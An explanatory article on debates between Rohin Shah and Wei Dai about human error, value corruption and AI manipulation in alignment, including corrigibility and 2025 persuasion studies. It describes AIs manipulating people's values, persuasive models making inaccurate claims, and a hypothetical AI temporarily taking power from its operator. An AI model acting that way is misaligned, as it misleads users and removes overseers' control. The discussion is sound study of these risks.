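# Rohin Shah and Wei Dai on human error, manipulation and philosophy in AI safety

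## The two writers, their discussions and the problem Dai raised

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want. Between November 2018 and early 2019, Rohin Shah and Wei Dai, who both wrote regularly on the subject, argued about a problem that could remain even if alignment succeeded. People are often mistaken about what they want, and other people or machines can change what they want. An AI that serves them faithfully may therefore serve their mistakes as well. Dai thought this problem was large and neglected, and wanted AI researchers to start working on it. Shah agreed that it existed but was less sure how much it mattered, and he suspected that policy and better-prepared people might deal with much of it. They argued almost entirely in comment threads on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for alignment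 researchers.

Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* still listed him as one in August 2019. He wrote the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new papers and posts and added a paragraph headed "Rohin's opinion" to many of them. He was also publishing a series of posts on value learning, the attempt to have an AI infer people's values from their behaviour. In December 2018 he described himself as still new to AI safety.

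Dai had been in the field much longer. Outside it, people know him as the computer engineer who proposed b-money, a 1998 design for electronic cash that the Bitcoin paper cites. On LessWrong he was better known for his work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. By 2018 he was writing about what he called human safety problems, the ways people, like machine-learning systems, may judge badly in unfamiliar or manipulated situations.

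### The exchanges

A third person set the terms of the argument. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, was developing a training method in which a person works with AI helpers on questions too hard for the person alone, and a new AI learns from the results. Christiano (2018), in *Iterated Amplification*, collected his essays on the method, and one of the first essays in the collection gave the definition of alignment that Shah defended and Dai found too narrow. The main discussions between Shah and Dai took place under three posts:

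- November 2018, under Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). Christiano had first published the essay on 7 April and reposted it on the forums in mid-November. Shah's newsletter linked to it on 19 November.
- December 2018, under Dai's "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates the post to 16 December and its companion piece, "Three AI Safety Related Ideas", to 13 December. Shah then made the pair the lead item in an issue of his newsletter.
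- February 2019 onwards, under a post of 10 February. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, republished a comment of his as a post, so that he could refer people to it. He and Shah wrote 22 of the 31 comments beneath it, 19 of them in discussion with each other. Their exchange began when Shah posted a draft of his newsletter opinion there and Dai objected to it.

### What it means for an AI to do what someone wants

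In his essay, Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The operator, whom Shah and Dai also call the overseer, is the person or group the AI defers to. The end user, who buys the product, may be someone else.

The important word in the definition is "trying". Suppose H prefers oranges, but the AI believes H likes apples and buys some. Christiano counts the AI as aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. An aligned AI can also misread an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by mistake while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano wanted a name for the problem of motive alone, separate from problems such as "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy".

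Shah welcomed this. In a comment that several readers later called the clearest account of the essay, he described it as a way of dividing the whole task in two: first build an AI that is trying to do what we want, then make it competent enough to succeed. He considered the first half, which he called the motivation problem, the urgent one. Dai thought the division was useful, but he disliked that it put helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs, in the "competence" half, which suggested that they could wait. He thought some of that half was crucial and urgent.

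Dai and Christiano also understood the word "wants" differently. Dai at first took Christiano to mean what a person wants now. A man at a party may want another drink in this sense, even if he knows, thinking about the next morning, that he would rather not have one. Christiano answered that he meant an idealised want, which is hard to define but makes some allowance for what the person would think on learning more. Dai acknowledged that this misunderstanding accounted for a big part of the difference he had seen between their definitions. Clearing it up doesn't remove the practical difficulty, because an AI can only learn what a person would want on reflection from evidence, and much of that evidence comes from the person as he is today.

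A corrigible AI defers to particular people, helps them in the way they wish and lets them correct it. Similarly, a good decorator who thinks dark green is a mistake tells the owner so, paints the room dark green anyway, and stops if the owner has second thoughts. Christiano described an AI that he would call aligned but not corrigible. It has a definition of his long-term values and pursues them very effectively, but it might temporarily take power away from him in order to expand faster and keep him safer. In the arguments between Shah and Dai, the AI is nearly always corrigible, and the problems come from the people it defers to.

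### Ways for judgment to fail

Dai took two of his ideas from machine learning. One is distributional shift, a change from the situations in which a system was trained or tested to different ones. For example, a driver who learned on dry roads may skid into a ditch on the first icy morning because she drives as she always has. Distributional shift can cause harm even if nobody intends it.

An adversarial example is an input chosen or built to make a system give a wrong answer. For example, an old vending machine will accept a metal washer cut to the size and weight of a coin. The machine may handle ordinary coins correctly for years and still accept the washer, because the washer's maker was looking for an input that the machine gets wrong.

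Value corruption is a change in someone's values that the person would reject if he could reflect on it well. Suppose someone downloads a game for the train, and two years later he plans his evenings around it and no longer minds that his friends have stopped calling. If his earlier self would have been appalled, and he would be too if he thought it through carefully, the change counts as corruption even if he is now content. The game's designers may have intended this or may only have wanted him to enjoy himself. The hard part of the definition is "reflect on it well". People also change their values for good reasons, and Christiano was wary of the word "corruption" because it implies a sharper line between the two kinds of change than anyone knows how to draw.

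That line is partly a question for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed. Two people who get different answers to a long division can check the steps until they find the mistake and agree that it is one. They have no such procedure if they disagree about whether a man must keep a promise to someone who has since died, and each may end the discussion more confident than before. Dai says that solving metaphilosophy would mean understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning.

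### Dai's two problems

Machine-learning systems have trouble with distributional shift and adversarial examples. Dai saw no reason to expect whatever produces people's value judgments to do better, though Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it looked. In his December post, Dai drew two problems from the comparison. The first was "How to prevent 'aligned' AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?"

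The AI in this question is doing its best for its user, but Dai described several ways it might still do harm. It could give people great power faster than they can mature morally, or put them in situations so strange that their values give more or less random answers. It could offer them things that part of their motivation cannot resist, such as far more addictive versions of today's video games and social media. It could try to find out what its user likes most, but a powerful search for whatever a person will rate highest is also, in effect, a search for inputs that the person rates wrongly. The user might also ask the AI for moral arguments and get some that are extremely persuasive but false.

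Shah's summary for his newsletter gives an example of where this might lead, a paradise in which everyone takes pleasant drugs without side effects all day. Its inhabitants would be unlikely ever to check whether this was what they had wanted. Dai granted that new technology would cause some of these problems even without AI, but he expected AI to make them much worse by speeding up invention, so that new technologies arrive faster than people learn to handle them.

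The second question is "How to defend against intentional attempts by AIs to corrupt human values?" Dai foresaw a world of many AIs, some unaligned and others aligned to somebody else. An AI's owner would then have a strong incentive to use it to shift other people's values in his favour, even if they lose more than he gains.

Dai thought the attacker would have the easier job. Manipulating someone is a straightforward optimisation problem, because it is easy to measure whether the target has adopted the new values or begun to act in ways that benefit the attacker. The defender's AI must tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to write down that distinction. The target could refuse all outside contact, even with other people, since they might unknowingly pass on an AI's words, but Dai thought this would badly harm the target's own moral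 development. He added that the contest favours those with simple goals, because an AI does not know exactly what to promote and protect when its owner has complicated values and is unsure about many of them.

Dai had no experimental evidence for either problem in 2018. His argument for the first depends on how closely people resemble machine-learning systems. His argument for the second depends on incentives and on the claim that manipulation has a clear measure of success. That claim supports slightly less than he concluded from it. A clear measure gives an AI something to train on, which makes manipulation easier to learn, but it doesn't show that people are easy to manipulate.

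### Five routes to a good outcome

The February post put these worries inside a larger argument, one that Dai said he had been pushing "since the early days", apparently without much success. A good long-term future, he argued, seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. He had originally thought of three ways for that to happen with AI, and other people had since suggested two more. In his numbering they are:

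1. People settle every important philosophical question in advance and build the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy and program that into the AI, which then solves philosophical problems on its own.
3. People program the AI to learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or to use simulated humans to solve the problems.
4. Everyone coordinates to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives and before anyone colonises space. Humans, perhaps with AI help, then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, a period known as the long reflection.
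5. People program AIs to be corrigible to their users, and enough of those users care about getting philosophy right.

The first route requires a finished set of answers, while the second requires only a method that can separate sound arguments from merely persuasive ones. Dai later classed his own proposal, the hybrid approach, under the second and third routes. An AI built this way would rely on the judgment of idealised humans, whom it imagines living in safe and familiar conditions, and could use that judgment to undo the corruption of real users afterwards.

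The fourth route depends on everyone waiting. Dai thought he got the idea of such a long reflection from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. He himself guessed that people would be fairly likely to need at least a hundred years, which he considered strategically not very different from needing a million.

The fifth route, which both men later called "approach 5", depends on three conditions. The AIs must keep the philosophically careful users safe and secure their "fair share" of the universe for them until somebody solves the problems. There must be enough of these users for the future as a whole to turn out mostly good. And a lack of philosophical knowledge must not cause a disaster in the meantime. Dai had written about human safety problems partly in reply to this suggestion, to show how hard it would be to keep people safe while they waited.

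Dai concluded that it seems hard to follow any of the five routes without something going wrong, given those problems as well as competition between AI developers and the difficulty of getting everyone to coordinate. A commenter called Shmi distrusted the form of the argument because, he wrote, lists of the only possible ways to do something usually show a lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed only the ways people had come up with so far, and that it is useful evidence that a problem is hard if people have worked on it for some time and every plausible approach looks hard. Shmi accepted this but gave a cautionary example from physics. Theorists once found an apparently unavoidable flaw in a whole class of quantum theories, and Shmi said that Soviet physicists rejected the approach for years because of it. Quantum electrodynamics, which belongs to that class, still became the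 most precise theory in physics, even though its mathematical inconsistency has not been fixed. He suspected that alignment might also make adequate progress without resolving its philosophical problems, and saw a hint of this in the fifth route.

Another commenter, William_S, asked how much philosophy a good future needs. He suggested that a pretty good future might be easy to achieve, and that perhaps only the best possible one requires all the answers. Dai conceded "a significant chance that we could just get lucky" in this way. For instance, influencing universes larger and richer than our own might prove impossible or pointless, and then never working out how to do it would do no harm. But he did not think anyone trying to minimise the risk of catastrophe should count on such luck. William_S was persuaded that philosophy deserves more effort because a great deal of value is at stake,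 which is a weaker conclusion than that the future is doomed without it. Dai referred him back to the two problems from December, for which he saw few remedies other than a lot more philosophical progress.

Shah and Dai agreed more about the diagnosis than the length of their threads suggests. When Dai asked what he thought the root of the problem was, Shah replied that humans don't generalise well to unfamiliar situations, especially on moral questions, and that progress keeps producing such situations. Dai said that this made sense. But an argument that every route is hard is much less persuasive to someone who trusts one of them, and Shah was most optimistic about the fifth route. That left the question of how much of the problem remains if AI does what its operators want.

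## Whether human judgment fails as machine-learning systems do

If an AI does what its operators want, the remaining danger depends on how well the operators judge, especially in situations nobody has faced before. Dai expected them to judge badly in such situations because he thought of people as partly a kind of machine-learning system.

His argument begins with the trouble machines have with distributional shift and adversarial examples. Training an image classifier on labelled pictures corrects its mistakes on those pictures but not on pictures unlike them, so its answer to an unfamiliar picture is partly accidental.

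Dai then claimed that people are partly built the same way, out of "ML-like modules" that nobody designed with much foresight. A person's sense that something is cruel or unfair also developed under a small fraction of possible circumstances. He concluded that people probably judge sensibly only within a limited range of situations.

Dai gave an example in the comments under his companion post of 13 December. A man playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. He must decide whether it would be wrong to switch it off, whether saving the game first would help, even if he never means to load it again, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in many other copies of the game across the galaxy. Dai did not trust gut feeling to answer such questions. Leaving the game on is not a safe choice either, because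 if switching it off is harmless, the man may be wasting resources that could do more good elsewhere.

Shah's summary of Dai's idea in the Alignment Newsletter used a more familiar case, the many different answers people give to trolley problems, in which someone can save several people from a runaway tram by causing the death of one. Such disagreement is fairly weak evidence, because it shows that people judge strange cases differently but not whose judgment has failed or whether there is a right answer.

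### A small safe region

Nobody in the discussion denied that people have blind spots. Christiano accepted that people behave badly in some situations and that manipulating values is much easier than deliberating well, but he asked what else the comparison with machine learning added, since the remedies looked quite different to him. He attributed the remaining disagreement to mildly different views of how important and tractable the various problems were. He kept working on alignment in his own narrower sense, where he had built up knowledge that would be hard to pass on.

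Dai answered that the comparison had changed his mind about how common the failures are. He had thought of human errors as something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in "a small, hard to define region" of possible situations, with a lot of bad behaviour around it.

If human judgment is reliable in most situations and fails only in a few, a new situation will usually be fine, and people can report errors as they find them. If it is reliable only in a narrow range of situations, most new situations are dangerous, people may not know when they have left that range, and fixing known errors one at a time won't help much. Dai therefore wanted much more distrust of human judgment and a higher estimate of how hard the problem would be to solve or avoid.

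The weakest part of the argument is the inference that human judgment fails as machine-learning systems do. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai left it to sceptics to explain why people should do better, and Shah offered two reasons.

### Can reasoning catch what intuition misses?

Shah expected people's quick, intuitive value judgments to be "horribly wrong anywhere outside of current environments". But people can also reason deliberately and have some idea of what they know and don't know, which Shah thought should let them notice when something is fooling their intuition. For example, a shopper may feel a strong urge to buy a watch at ninety per cent off and still stop to ask why the seller is in a hurry. It wasn't obvious to him that conclusions reached through deliberate reasoning would be as unreliable as intuitive ones.

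Dai thought it plausible that explicit reasoning eventually leads to correct judgments, given enough time and friendly people to discuss things with. But it can often be wrong in the short or medium run, and perhaps only the small fraction of people who are especially good at it would ever get there. He also thought that reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, which are extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. Someone can follow such an argument carefully and still be misled, because each step looks sound to him.

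He did accept that people have a safety mechanism here. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, and a person feels confused when they disagree. Dai saw several ways for this to break down:

- Both can be wrong in the same direction. This happens fairly often when someone wants a conclusion to be true, because he feels that it is right and then finds reasons for it.
- One can be so confident that it overrides the other.
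- Even when the check works and the person notices that he is confused about his values, it isn't clear what the safe thing to do is.

The mechanism may often be enough to stop people from exploiting each other. Dai doubted it would withstand "heavier optimization power", meaning a system that can search much harder than any human for whatever will get past it. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults might be cases where human manipulators had already succeeded. These cases show that the mechanism can fail on a large scale even without AI. But Dai's argument depends on how much worse a machine would be, and the cases are less useful for estimating that.

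A commenter under the companion post thought Dai had it backwards, and that reflection was the danger and instinct the safety check. For example, someone may have a grand theory that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, and only a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong but saw no alternative to learning to do it better, since instinct is no guide to things like the creatures in the computer game. He later added that intuition and reasoning should be seen as checks on each other.

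Dai also asked Shah whether anyone had tried the same approach in machine learning, with systems of different kinds checking each other. Shah knew of some related work, though only from conversation. An image altered to fool one deep-learning system tends to fool others with a different architecture, so combining several of them mostly doesn't help. Some researchers had trained separate detectors for altered images. Others had turned to older methods, such as comparing a new picture with the most similar known ones, which tended to be harder to fool. The fact that the same image tends to fool several systems favours Dai slightly, because it shows that a second check helps little if it has the same weaknesses as the first. Neither man claimed to know whether a person's intuition and reasoning are as alike as two neural networks.

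Shah's other reason for doubt was that explicit reasoning has worked in environments far outside the one in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on adversarial examples very close to the pictures they were trained on. People can land aircraft and run central banks, which their distant ancestors never had to do. But an attacker can make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing an ordinary photograph too slightly for a person to notice. If people failed after such small changes, they would hardly get through a normal day. The most striking evidence about machines therefore concerns a kind of fragility that people don't seem to share to the same degree.

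This is a good objection to simply applying conclusions about machines to people, but success in engineering is only modest evidence about moral judgment. Much of the success of explicit reasoning has been in areas where failures expose mistakes. An engineer with a bad theory of lift finds out when the aircraft doesn't fly, but someone with a bad theory of what is worth wanting may never find out, particularly if the theory also changes what they count as a bad result.

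Dai proposed that persuasive but wrong arguments are adversarial examples for reasoning. Shah agreed "on balance" but thought the case was less clear than Dai did, because people had already achieved so much through reasoning. By the end, they disagreed about how large the safe region is, and neither had a way to measure it.

### Why researchers had said so little

Dai was also puzzled that he had to make the comparison. It seemed obvious to him, yet he appeared to be the first to publicise it, and when he had raised it more quietly with people working on machine-learning safety, most had said nothing. He wondered whether they were too absorbed in narrow technical problems, afraid of bad publicity, too optimistic, or under pressure from badly designed institutions. He said he wanted to know partly to judge where his own efforts would be most useful.

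Shah thought he had once had a narrow technical focus, but he doubted that this was true of people who had been in the field longer. He did find it harder to publish papers on the topic. His main explanation was that writing in public takes time, which researchers spend on their own projects instead. He wouldn't have commented so much himself if he hadn't been writing the newsletter. He took silence as a weak sign of agreement, because people usually comment on a post when they disagree with it and say nothing when they agree.

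Shah also thought that many researchers had a reason to wait. Improving safety step by step as AI becomes more capable seemed much more tractable to him than solving the whole problem at once, and researchers who expect to work this way can leave human error for later. Dai said that waiting made sense, but that they should at least acknowledge that there is a problem to solve later. Shah agreed. He guessed that in private most of them would call it worth thinking about, though they might agree only that the problem is plausible enough to deserve thought, not that it exists.

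Some evidence supports Shah's account. He said people at CHAI had discussed whether humans have adversarial examples, though usually in vision rather than in values. Dai had noticed that Shah applied distributional shift to human values in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Featured on AI Alignment Podcast* (2018) publicized the interview on 17 December. Shah replied that he had been talking about the idea before Dai's posts but had never written about it, and that the posts had probably made him more likely to bring it up. Another commenter had seen many discussions of the same worries under other names, such as the misuse of AI or temptations stronger than anything in nature, but still thought the subject under-discussed and Dai's framing productive.

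Dai, though, was complaining about approaches to AI safety that seemed to assume humans are safe, and whose designers said nothing when he pointed this out. Such a design is still flawed even if its designers privately agree with him. When he raised the problem in connection with a DeepMind paper, a researcher there answered that the team was thinking about it but had left it out of the paper to concentrate on aligning one AI with one user. Dai objected that some remedies for human error might be part of that task. Eric Drexler, who was then finishing a report on AI, told Dai that his two problems were "critically important". The published report ran to hundreds of pages, and by Dai's count it gave the subject three short paragraphs, which he thought were already in the draft before his posts. Shah was probably right about what many researchers believed, but their agreement led to so little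 work that it looked much like neglect from the outside, and Shah's newsletter also called the problems neglected.

### Experiments on persuasion

Dai later said he would love to see empirical evidence of how much of a problem human safety is. Experiments on persuasion by AI could provide some, because persuasion is easy to measure, as Dai had argued. Christiano used this point in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, arguing that trial and error can teach a system to persuade people but not to help them work out what is true, and he thanked Dai for sharpening the example.

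In the largest test so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and those in the main groups discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers then compared their later ratings with those of a control group. When they combined the methods that worked best, they estimated an average shift of about 16 points, and about 26 among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. Somewhat over a third of the effect of an ordinary conversation remained a month later.

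Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive and better instructions up to 27 per cent, while tailoring the conversation to the individual made little difference. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and in the most persuasive set-up roughly three claims in ten were inaccurate. This is close to what Dai had feared, because optimising harder for agreement produced arguments that were more convincing but less true.

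Effects on voters' choices can be smaller. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points.

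Most of these people kept much of their original view after a short conversation, unlike an image classifier that confidently changes its answer after an invisible change to a picture. This favours Shah's position. But a few minutes with a model from 2024 or 2025 is light pressure compared with what Dai had in mind, and an average can hide a minority whose views changed a lot.

A change of belief also doesn't necessarily mean that someone's values have been corrupted. Someone who supports a tax because he has the wrong figures for what it would raise may change his mind when he sees the right ones, without any change in his values. Invented figures could also change his mind, and although he would have been misled, he might still want what he wanted before. To find corruption, the researchers would have had to establish whether participants would reject the change after careful and well-informed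 thought, which a rating from 0 to 100 can't show.

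## Whether an AI that defers to people would protect their values

People with fragile judgment might still be safe if a capable AI looked after them. In November 2018 Shah thought this would be fairly easy to arrange. In the thread under Christiano's essay, he wrote that a well-motivated AI would probably realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai agreed that realising this was easy, but thought that helping people was much harder.

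Dai also doubted that an AI could recognise a high-impact action before it knew what people valued. For example, a negative utilitarian, who thinks that morality is only about reducing suffering, might believe he should spend everything he has on preventing the colonisation of space, and so see spending the money on anything else as an irreversible loss. Shah's proposal was more modest. He thought an AI could learn which actions people would find crazy and ask before taking them, just as most employees know what needs their manager's approval. A commenter called TurnTrout, who was working on ways to limit an AI's impact, had unpublished experiments that supported Shah. When he penalised an AI for changing how well it could achieve various other goals, it behaved as he wanted even if those goals were simple or random. An AI may therefore be able to avoid drastic actions without knowing what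 people value, but it still needs someone to tell it what to do instead.

### What the operators care about

Shah explained his view with two extreme cases. In one, the operators agree that metaphilosophy is hard and has to be solved. He assumed that people who want to solve it will eventually succeed, once they no longer have to worry about food, shelter or disease and can deliberate as long as they need. The AI then only has to stay deferential and help when they ask, perhaps by raising arguments they have missed. A well-motivated AI should raise only arguments that it thinks are probably true.

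In the other case, the operators see no need to solve metaphilosophy, and Shah was very pessimistic that any AI would help them do it anyway. An AI that learns its goals from such people will probably learn that the problem doesn't matter. The only solution he could imagine was to write the right goal directly into the AI, which he thought was hopeless. He knew that reality would fall somewhere between these extremes, and he was quite unsure whether people would see the need on their own. But the comparison convinced him that the task was mainly to persuade people, especially the operators, rather than to build a different kind of AI.

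Dai asked what the operators would be agreeing to, and whether Shah wanted them to stop technological development until someone had solved metaphilosophy. Shah preferred to leave that decision to the people and AIs of the time, who might stop all development or only put off colonising space.

Even in the favourable case, the operators must keep caring about philosophy while the AI works for them. Dai thought the AI could change what they cared about merely by consulting them.

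### Questions that people can safely answer

Dai asked Shah to think of a human as a badly designed AI, "full of security holes" and confused about its own goals. A much more powerful AI seeks this person's approval for an action, for example offering everyone a treatment that ends grief. The person has never faced such a choice, so his answer may be more or less arbitrary. Hearing the treatment described may also change what he wants, and the AI might then mistake his new wish for one he had all along.

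The AI therefore has to find smaller questions that he can safely handle, and infer from his answers what he would say about the whole choice if he could consider it safely. A social worker does something similar when she needs to know which parent a six-year-old boy would rather live with. If she asks him outright, she may frighten him or get the answer he thinks she wants, so she asks about his week instead.

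She knows a lot about six-year-olds, though, while the AI may be asking about things that nobody has thought about. If it chooses badly, it may corrupt the person or draw the wrong conclusion about what he would approve of. Dai called this a problem of competence, because the AI might be trying to do what the person wants and still harm him by asking.

Shah accepted that this would be hard if a person had to judge correctly whether any possible action was good. He proposed gradually expanding what the AI does, so that people have time to work out what they want. They would answer its questions very cautiously and deliberate at length before approving anything with a large impact, such as ending grief.

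This makes the problem much smaller, as long as people can go slowly. Dai pointed out that cautious AIs would be at a disadvantage against AIs whose owners accept more risk, and Shah agreed that this would make things harder. In February 2019 Dai added that in a fast-moving world even a deferential AI might need to ask about many things it was unsure of. He also thought people could want to be cautious without knowing how. For example, it might be safest never to give anyone enormous power over AI, but he didn't see how to arrange that without causing other problems.

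Shah thought none of this was really about AI. People who don't know how to be cautious would have to work that out with or without an AI, and he thought an AI was unlikely to do something risky while helping them. A question that would corrupt someone if an AI asked it would presumably also corrupt them if they thought of it themselves. He suggested that the overseers could first develop a theory of value corruption with the AI's help, while the AI held back any question that might be dangerous. Dai had also cited Alex Zhu's argument that an AI may run into trouble while still learning to do philosophy well, even if it knows it needs to learn. Shah asked why people who are still learning don't face the same risks today.

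People probably do encounter questions that corrupt their values without an AI's help, but more slowly. A person might never think of the most corrupting question, whereas an AI that searches widely for them might reach it in a week. Shah's proposal to hold back dangerous questions is more convincing, because the AI can be overcautious without losing much. It doesn't need to know exactly which questions corrupt people if it can identify a large set that clearly don't. However, some of the research on value corruption would be about the same questions the AI is holding back.

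### Users and overseers

The person who supervises an AI may not be the person it serves, although the discussion so far has treated them as one. In December 2018 Christiano explained that in his method the overseer might be, for example, an engineer at Google and the user a visitor to Google's website. Training the engineer well doesn't make the visitor any wiser. Dai noted that such an AI would also defer to the visitor only within limits. It wouldn't hand over its source code or explain how to break into a bank, and it certainly wouldn't let the visitor switch it off or modify it.

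Shah relied mainly on the overseers to prevent unintentional corruption. He expected people who care about philosophy to worry about their values drifting, since many researchers already did. If they made this worry clear to a corrigible AI and were cautious enough, it would try not to corrupt them. But Dai pointed out that companies compete for customers, so their AIs will have to give end users what they ask for, and the users would then need to be cautious too. The companies could all agree to withhold certain technologies, but someone might leak or reinvent them, and smaller firms could then sell people the risky things they wanted.

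Shah agreed that AIs sold to end users would defer to them, but he hoped that most of the power would stay with the overseers. Users could hurt themselves, but broader governance would stop them from seriously harming everyone else. Dai might worry that users with corrupted values would then vote for a bad future. Shah said he would be quite afraid of giving voters control over powerful AI even if nobody had corrupted their values, so he didn't think corruption was the main problem there.

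Dai had asked in November what would happen if a few corrupted people, or their AIs, did enormous harm. Shah wanted to prevent this without technical research, by persuading everyone to be cautious or by gaining a large enough lead over others to enforce caution. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that giving everyone their own share of the universe wouldn't solve the problem either, because people might be horrified by what others did with theirs.

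Dai thought that leaving most of the power with the overseers would corrupt them in its own way, and Shah agreed that this was a problem. Shah had suggested in November that an AI could learn from history that power corrupts and that people haven't liked the results. When Dai asked how an AI would predict the effects of new technologies, which may be unlike anything in the past, Shah said that he had mainly been thinking of one person gaining a lot of power. Predicting what a new technology would do to people's values seemed quite hard to him, though perhaps AI could do it. He thought that an AI that knew the effects could fairly easily tell whether people would welcome them.

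In December they had also discussed whether training could make the people supervising AI safer. Shah hoped good training would free them from human safety problems, which would make the technical work much easier. Each AI would have its own highly trained supervisor and would learn from that person to consider whether people were ready for a technology before providing it. Dai asked whether these supervisors would also have to stop anyone without the same training from running an AI. Shah answered "Probably?" and said he hadn't thought about it much. Dai thought this much power would carry a high risk of corrupting the supervisors, and that it would be hard to devise training that reliably prevented this. Shah agreed that it could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled the idea out.

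These answers work against each other, because overseers who protect users more strictly from their own risky wishes also have more power, and more depends on their judgment. Shah didn't say who would supervise the overseers.

### Alice, Bob and deliberate manipulation

In November Shah hoped that aligned AIs would mostly run the world, leaving unaligned ones with few opportunities to manipulate anyone. Dai replied that if an AI is aligned to Alice, and she has something to gain by manipulating Bob, its alignment won't stop her from using it to do so.

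Shah answered that a technology that made Alice smarter would create the same problem. He thought it would be easiest to deal with people like Alice directly, instead of trying to build an AI that corrects for her bad intentions against her wishes. Shah and Christiano both wanted aligned AIs to be as capable as unaligned ones, so that nobody would have an economic reason to use the unaligned ones. Bob's AI could then perhaps defend him against Alice's. Shah acknowledged that defence might be much harder than attack, and that he hadn't really thought about this before.

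If Alice manipulates Bob into sincerely wanting what she wants him to want, an AI that defers to Bob will serve that new wish. To protect his earlier values, the AI would have to stop the manipulation before it worked, or have a record of those values and give it more weight than what Bob now wants.

When Dai returned to the subject in February, Shah was still very unsure about deliberate corruption. He admitted that "corrigibility + good overseers does not clearly solve it" and wanted to see more work on it. He saw it as a matter of incentives and thought researchers should find out whether people will have reasons to corrupt each other's values and how to change those reasons. He asked what a technical solution would even look like, other than handcuffs that stop an AI from ever corrupting anyone's values. Dai saw no need to choose between technical work and work on incentives.

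Changing incentives is a reasonable way to deal with Alice, who knows what she is doing and could be punished for it. But fraud laws rely heavily on victims discovering that someone has cheated them. If Alice has successfully changed Bob's values, he won't complain and may defend her. Governments would need another way to detect the manipulation, so they would still have to solve the technical problem of distinguishing it from honest persuasion.

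### Shah's dilemma about technical solutions

Shah also argued more generally that technical research was the wrong way to deal with these problems. If a technical solution makes an AI do something the operator would want on reflection, an AI with the right motivation would do it too, so researchers only need to solve the motivation problem. If the solution makes the AI do something the operator would object to on reflection, it is hard to see where the AI would get its instructions or why the operator would use it.

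Shah considered the objection that the operator might want something he can't get for himself, such as worldwide coordination, and that researchers might invent a way to achieve it. Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would be in the same position as those researchers. For instance, if people could coordinate by handing control to simple programs that reliably cooperate with one another, the AI could suggest this itself.

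Dai gave two examples of technical solutions. One was an AI that helps its user with philosophical questions at least as well as with technical ones. The user could ask it whether a new technology was likely to corrupt him, or whether a moral argument was sound or just extremely persuasive. Dai suggested several ways to build it, such as adapting Christiano's method to philosophical questions or training an AI to imitate human philosophers.

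The user would presumably want this AI on reflection, so by Shah's argument solving the motivation problem should be enough. But Christiano's definition counts an AI as aligned even if it makes moral or psychological mistakes, and a well-meaning AI that can't recognise a bad argument may pass it on. Shah could answer that a well-motivated AI would try to become better at philosophy, but it would have to succeed before its mistakes changed the people it was trying to help.

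Later in the thread, Dai gave a related example of an AI that imitates a well-meaning person and can put questions to a superintelligent machine. If the AI asks carelessly, the machine may start working towards something terrible. Dai wondered whether this was a failure of motivation or competence. Shah said the imitation was well motivated but incompetent. If he had to judge the whole system, he would say it failed on motivation, mostly because it had no single motivation. Incompetence in one part of a system can therefore leave the whole badly motivated, which makes it riskier to solve motivation first and leave competence for later.

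Dai's other example was an AI that knows its user's true values. Someone would first have to solve metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The AI could then protect the user from manipulation and, if he became corrupted anyway, restore his values once it was powerful enough. Shah's question about where the AI would get its instructions is a strong objection here, since nobody has solved metaethics. His question about why anyone would use the AI is weaker. A man who plans to drink may give a friend his car keys at the start of the evening because he knows he will ask for them back at midnight and wants the friend to refuse. Someone could similarly choose an AI that will later refuse to obey him, as long as he chooses it before he is corrupted.

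The dilemma also leaves out people who care only a little about protecting their values. Dai had told Christiano that many users might be like this, in which case researchers could help a great deal by making protection easy. He also thought it would be much easier to convince a small number of AI designers to build in this help than to convince every user to ask for it. Christiano agreed that designers could influence how people's values change through technology that users accept as the default, but he thought they should be careful, because some of the designers' gain would be other people's loss. Most people never change the default settings on a phone, for example, so whoever chooses those settings has some influence over them without opposing anything they want.

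### The hybrid approach

Dai's hybrid approach, from his post of 13 December, starts with idealised humans, such as computer emulations of people's brains living together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual world. Nobody outside could manipulate them, and they wouldn't have to face anything strange before they were ready. The AI's ultimate goal would be to do what these people would want once they had thought everything through.

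No computer could run such a simulation in practice. Dai proposed telling the AI that for now it can best serve this goal by learning from real people, a solution he credited to a hint from the researcher Vladimir Nesov. The AI might imitate them or infer their values from their behaviour. If they become corrupted later, the AI may by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealised people would want.

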